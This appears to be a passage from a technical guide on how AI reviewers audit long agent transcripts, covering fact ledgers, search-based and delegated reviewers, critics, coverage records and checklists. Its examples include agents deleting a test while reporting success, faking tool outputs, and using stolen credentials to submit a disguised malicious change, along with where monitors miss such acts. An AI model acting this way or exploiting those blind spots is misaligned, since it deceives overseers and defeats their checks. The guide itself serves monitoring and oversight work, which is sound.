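Suppose the passages contain 200 relevant facts and the ledgers include 184 of them, or 92%. The 95% interval is about 87% to 95%, or somewhat wider if the ledgers tend to miss several facts from the same passage. If the ledgers include 66 of 68 facts from the beginning, 55 of 66 from the middle and 63 of 66 from the end, most of the missing facts come from the middle. The evaluator should then try shorter segments and repeat the check.

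Random passages rarely contain a harmful action, so the evaluator should also be tested on the matched pairs used to test ordinary reviewers. Suppose there are 200 harmful runs. The ledger records the harmful action in 170 of them, and the second model flags 153 of those and none of the other 30. Recall is then 76.5%. Extraction caused 30 of the 47 misses and judging caused 17, so extraction should be improved first.

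The tracing program can make mistakes too. In *Write Once, Check Many*, a program searched the original transcripts for 10,060 values from the prose ledgers and found only 82% of them. The researchers checked ten of the unmatched values by hand, and all ten were program errors, such as reading "$850M" as $850. A person should therefore check a sample of unmatched values before concluding that the ledger contains invented ones.

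The evaluator should also count transcripts for which the first model produces no ledger. Some specially trained models in the study repeated entries until they reached their output limit, and one did so on 15 of 159 computer-use runs. Most of the study's tests scored a missing ledger as a pass. An audit should instead record these runs as unreviewed, along with any run the first model refuses to read. Yang and colleagues' scoring guide gave refusals the highest suspicion score, which would count an innocent run as harmful if the first model refused to read it.

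## Reviewers that search the transcript and delegate reading

An agentic reviewer can go back to the transcript for more information, whereas a judging model that reads a ledger has only the facts that an earlier step extracted. The transcript stays in a file outside the reviewer's context, and the reviewer has tools to search it, open passages and sometimes inspect the files and systems that the agent under review worked on. After each result, the reviewer chooses what to look at next. It ends with a verdict that cites the messages it relies on. The investigating agent in OpenAI's monitoring system works this way.

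In the 600,000-token example, such a reviewer might start with the agent's last message, where the agent says that all tests pass. It searches for test reports, opens the earliest and the latest, and finds 212 tests in one and 211 in the other. It then searches for the missing test's name and finds the deletion at token 410,000. If each of these four passages is 5,000 tokens long, the reviewer has read about 3% of the transcript. But if the agent had also added a test during the run, both reports would list 212 tests, and the reviewer might have stopped before finding the deletion.

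### Fixed evidence and gathered evidence

Most of the reviewers described so far receive one fixed packet of text. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where *x* is the material under review, *C* is the supplied context, such as a scoring guide, and ŷ is the verdict. Evidence missing from both *x* and *C* cannot affect the verdict. An agentic judge instead repeats a loop:

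a_t ~ π(· | s_t), o_t = Ω(a_t), s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

At step *t*, state *s_t* holds what the judge has found so far. The judge's policy π chooses a check *a_t*, the environment Ω returns a result *o_t*, and the rule *u* adds that result to the state. When the loop ends at step *T*, the judge derives the verdict from *s_T*.

The choice of *u* matters a lot for long transcripts, because appending every result fills the context and summarising may drop evidence. Most systems in the survey keep only a short buffer of findings within a run.

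Under this definition, a judge is agentic only if at least one check obtains evidence, verifies a specific point or reconsiders a judgement in the light of another check. Extra calls or votes alone don't qualify. In the survey's comparison of small judge models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the agentic judges had no general advantage. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of answers, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. On RM-Bench, one agentic judge scored highest, at 83.7%, but the other four scored below all three ordinary judges. Both benchmarks supply fixed pairs of answers, so they are a poor guide to how a judge performs when it has to find its evidence.

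Some evidence isn't in the transcript, so even a perfect reader would miss it. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that when a coding agent runs a helper script, the transcript records one command but not the files the script changes, the servers it contacts or the processes it starts. A reviewer with access to the system could notice a deleted test by comparing the test folder before and after the run, without having to find the command that deleted it.

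### What tools added in AJ-Bench

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such access helps. They collected 516 records of agents' work on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software, and asked a judge to decide whether the agent had succeeded. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the result.

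With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The choice of model mattered about as much. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

F1 does not show which errors the tools prevented. A safety reviewer that misses harm is like a judge that accepts a failed run, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved unevenly at avoiding this error. For web research, the figures are for individual items in the agent's answer, not whole runs.

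| Task | Failures accepted, without tools | Failures accepted, with tools | Successes rejected, without tools | Successes rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |
| In-depth web research | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |

On the file tasks, the judge stopped rejecting good work but accepted as many failures as before. On the web research tasks, it accepted more failures. An evaluator who chose an agentic reviewer because of its F1 score could therefore catch no more misconduct.

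The judges usually looked in the right place. On the file tasks, DeepSeek misread a tool's output in about 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. In one case, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each outside it. The judge confirmed this for seven pairs, considered the correct reading of the instructions, and then accepted the agent's reading as "defensible".

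Raising the limit on tool calls improved scores, especially when the limit had been low. Raising reasoning effort helped less reliably, and GPT-5 mini's score fell from 76.0 at medium effort to 73.8 at high effort. *AJ-Bench* supports giving reviewers access to system state, but it did not vary transcript length, so it doesn't show that searching a long transcript works better than reading it.

### Delegating the reading

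A lead reviewer can also delegate the reading by starting a fresh reviewer, or reader, for each part of the transcript. Each reader returns a short finding, so the lead never holds the raw text. The table shows a budget for a transcript of 2 million tokens, about twice the context window of current frontier models.

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Transcript text for each of 40 readers | 50,000 |
| Question and task rules for each reader | 3,000 |
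| Read by all 40 readers together | 2,120,000 |
| Finding from each reader | 500 |
| Findings that the lead reads | 20,000 |

Neither the lead's context nor any reader's exceeds 53,000 tokens plus the answer, but delegation doesn't reduce the total reading. With Claude Fable 5.2, the readers cost about $17, and the lead's first reading of their findings cost 16 cents.

This resembles a review in segments, except that the lead can react to the readers' reports, which a reducer that only combines finished verdicts can't do. For example, if reader 3 reports that the user prohibited changes to a folder, the lead can ask the other readers whether the agent changed anything in it.

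The lead can also divide the work by question. One reader might search the whole transcript for changes to tests, and another for the use of passwords. Such a reader can connect events that are far apart, but it has to search the transcript instead of reading it in full, because eight readers that each read all 2 million tokens would process 16 million.

Each finding is only 1% as long as the text it summarizes, so it should include message numbers, short quotations and anything the reader was unsure about, not just "nothing suspicious".

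METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, is a large real example of delegated reading. It covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. The three investigators had six days on site and used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the analysis, often through several layers of sub-agents. One layer would not have been enough, because even a single 500-token finding per transcript would have given the lead reviewer 650,000 tokens to read. If intermediate reviewers each condensed the findings on 50 transcripts into 500 tokens, the lead would receive only 13,000 tokens, but facts could be lost at the extra stage.

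METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits and says it could not have done the work in that time without AI. It also describes serious errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A sweep for faked tool outputs identified 96 transcripts but missed at least one that METR knew about.

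The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocuous description. The investigators learned of this from a summary that did not make clear it was malicious and deceptive, which made it seem less serious. A lead reviewer that reads only findings could be misled in the same way.

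The work was hard to check because the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and short excerpts made little sense out of context. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but doubts it would have caught a lie. A reviewer model from another developer would reduce this concern.

### How the lead's context fills up again

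Delegation delays saturation, but the lead's context keeps growing. Suppose the lead starts with 20,000 tokens of findings and asks each of the 40 readers three more questions. If each answer is 500 tokens, the lead then holds 80,000 tokens. Opening 12 passages of 10,000 tokens to check the most serious findings would bring the total to 200,000, the reviewer's working length in the earlier invented test. If fresh readers check those passages instead and return 500 tokens each, the total is only 86,000.

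Xia and colleagues studied what happens to search agents as their contexts fill. They tested four open models on three sets of questions that take many searches to answer. Two of the sets use the web, and the third uses a fixed collection of documents. As runs grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, even on questions the same model usually answered correctly.

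Failed searches seemed to contribute, since among runs of similar length, those with more unproductive steps generally ended this way more often. Telling the model to continue made almost no difference. With GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the harder of the two web sets, the share of such endings fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Changing what stayed in the context helped much more. The researchers compared seven methods on two of the models. The table shows average accuracy over the three question sets.

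| What happens to the history | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stays | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summary when it reaches a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Summary every ten turns | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Summary when recent steps make little progress | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| At a set length, only the last tool result stays | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Only tool results from the last three turns stay | 60.1% | 59.9% |
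| Same, with a summary at a set length | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Sub-agents do parts of the work and return summaries | 64.9% | 57.5% |

All seven methods beat an unmanaged history on average. Delegation was the best method for Qwen but the worst for GLM. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's greater skill as an agent and found a similar pattern with a third model. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result gives good reason to test whether a particular lead reviewer delegates well.

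The methods also made the agents search for longer. With sub-agents, Qwen's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35% to 54%, while its average number of tool calls rose from 22 to 57. The share of runs in which the agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer fell from 53% to 6%, but 30% of runs now reached a limit before the agent answered.

Safety reviewers are probably also at risk of giving up early, and this is harder to detect in a review. Each search question had an answer, so "I could not find it" was clearly a failure, but "I found no misconduct" is often correct. A reviewer of a transcript without misconduct will also have a context full of searches that found nothing, which is when the search agents tended to stop. An evaluator should therefore record why each review ended and count a review that ran out of turns as incomplete. If a reviewer gives up early, starting a new one with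 an empty context is a better remedy than asking the first to keep looking.

Repeated runs also helped the search agents. Qwen's accuracy on BrowseComp was 53% when eight runs voted on the answer, and 62% when runs that had given up or were uncertain were removed before the vote. Separate searches can take different routes, so reruns may help an agentic reviewer more than a reviewer that reads the same text in the same order each time. But the filter would be harmful in an audit, because an uncertain reviewer may have found the only trace of a harmful action, and its report should go to a person.

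The study is a limited guide to reviewing. It excluded closed models because their developers usually hide the reasoning it analysed, and it did not cover software work. Its agents also knew what kind of answer they were looking for.

### Notes and a separate critic at Slack

Slack, the workplace messaging company, uses a team of agents to investigate security alerts. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains how they share information over hundreds of model requests. A Director chooses the questions, Experts search the relevant data and report findings, and a Critic checks those findings. No agent passes its message history to the next. Three documents replace it:

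- The Director's Journal contains short notes, each labelled as a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis. Every agent receives it.
- The Critic's Review gives each finding a credibility score from 0 to 1.
- The Critic's Timeline arranges the credible findings in order and names up to three important gaps.

The Critic starts with a summary of the findings, not the underlying data. It can open any tool call that an Expert cites, see what the tool returned and check whether the Expert used the right tool. Because the Critic reads much less than the Experts, Slack can afford a stronger model for this job. Over 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 63% as trustworthy or highly plausible and 26% as speculative or misguided. It rejects many findings, but Slack doesn't compare its scores with human judgements, so these figures don't show how often it is right.

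In Slack's example, a developer installed a package, and a rule wrongly flagged this as the loading of a kernel module, which is code that runs with full control of the computer. An Expert retrieved 6,046 events. The Critic confirmed that the commands had only requested information, and noted that a second Expert had looked in the wrong place. A transcript evaluator could use the same arrangement, with a critic that opens every message a reader cites.

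The Director wrote "false positive" in the Journal as a preliminary assessment before the four Experts reported, and all four agreed with it. They may well have been right, but they had all received the Journal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. In a safety audit, transcript readers should get the task's rules but not the lead reviewer's current theory.

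The Timeline also drops findings that conflict with the rest of the evidence or lack support from it. This helps remove invented events, but it may also drop a finding about a single harmful action in a day of ordinary work. The critic should judge such a finding by the message it cites, even if nothing else in the run supports it.

### What a search can leave unread

The main weakness of a searching reviewer is that it can miss behaviour it doesn't search for. A search for "delete" misses a test that the agent emptied instead of deleting. A critic doesn't solve this, because it checks only the findings it receives. If a reviewer opens 30 passages of 5,000 tokens each in a 2-million-token transcript, it reads 7.5% of the text. Good searches make that 7.5% far more informative than a random sample, but only for behaviour the reviewer can describe in advance.

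A coverage record shows how much the review left out. The software should produce it from the tool calls, because the reviewer's account may be wrong. In this invented record, 40 readers each received one part of the transcript before the lead began its search.

| Part of the transcript (tokens) | Covered by readers | Opened again by the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500,000 | 500,000 | 60,000 |
| 500,000 to 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
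| 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 | 450,000 | 35,000 |
| 1,500,000 to 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 90,000 |

One reader in the third part returned nothing, so 50,000 tokens remain unreviewed, and the evaluator should run that reader again. The lead never opened the second part, perhaps because there was nothing to check or perhaps because its searches used the wrong words. The evaluator can't tell which from the record, or whether a reader noticed everything in the text it received. But the record does prevent the evaluator from counting an unread passage as clean.

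If cheap scanners read the whole transcript first, the lead can start from their findings and its search depends less on its own ideas. A program can list every command, changed file and outside connection, while a small model reads each segment for refusals, claims of success and anything unusual. As UK AISI notes, this turns unstructured transcripts into structured data that evaluators can analyse further. With a model that costs a tenth as much as Fable 5.2, reading 2 million tokens would cost $1.60. The scanners should err towards flagging too much, because the lead can dismiss a false alarm but has no reason to open a segment that they didn't flag.

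Reading random passages helps check the work of both the scanners and the lead. Twenty passages of 5,000 tokens cover 5% of the transcript, so they have a 5% chance of including an action that happened once. If the agent did something 30 times at scattered points, the chance of including at least one instance is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Random reading can therefore reveal a habit that nobody thought to search for, though it will probably miss a single deleted test. It works best when the readers don't know what the lead has concluded.

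The evaluator should also write a fixed checklist before the search starts. Specific external checklists worked better than a general self-check in the small code-audit test described earlier. For a coding agent, the list might require the reviewer to:

- trace every claim in the final report to a tool output;
- compare the tests that existed at the start with those at the end;
- find every restriction set by the user and check the later actions it covers;
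- explain every use of a password or access key.

Each answer needs either a citation or a list of the searches that found nothing. Giving each checklist item to a fresh reader prevents earlier items from filling the context needed for later ones. In the 600,000-token example, comparing the tests would reveal the deletion even if the agent had added a new test to keep the total the same. A checklist covers only foreseeable problems, so it can't replace the first pass or the random passages.

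### Docent, a tool for human investigators

Transluce's Docent helps researchers search large collections of transcripts and have language models read them. When Transluce introduced the tool, it described how Docent had helped reveal that a security test lacked software packages its agents tried to use. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

In Docent, a coding agent now carries out the investigation, and a person can check each step. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (17 June 2026) announced that this system was in public alpha, an early release open to anyone. The user asks a question, and the agent writes a short program called an analysis plan. Its query steps select or count data by exact rules. Its reading steps send the selected material to a language model, which cites the passages behind its claims. Transluce chose this design because coding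 agents can misread data or pick convenient examples, and such mistakes are hard to spot in a finished report.

In a demonstration, the plan selected 200 successful runs from SWE-rebench, a software benchmark, and used GPT-5.5 to score each for cheating. Transluce says it found cases in about 15 minutes. Selecting only successful runs makes sense for finding inflated scores but would miss misconduct in failed runs. A human reviewer can notice that choice because the query is visible in the plan.

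Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the Docent documentation, explains that users can choose whether reading steps need their approval or start automatically. Docent keeps the results of unchanged steps, so a new question doesn't require repeating all the earlier reading. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes how the agent can identify the main failure in each run, group similar failures, and then divide the groups until each one suggests a specific fix.

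A model using Docent still has limits on what it can read well. A reading step that takes a transcript as input gives the model the full text. For long material, Transluce recommends sampling transcripts at random or summarising each one before grouping the results. It also warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference even when there is no valid one. It advises having the model measure the same thing in each run separately and letting a person compare the results.
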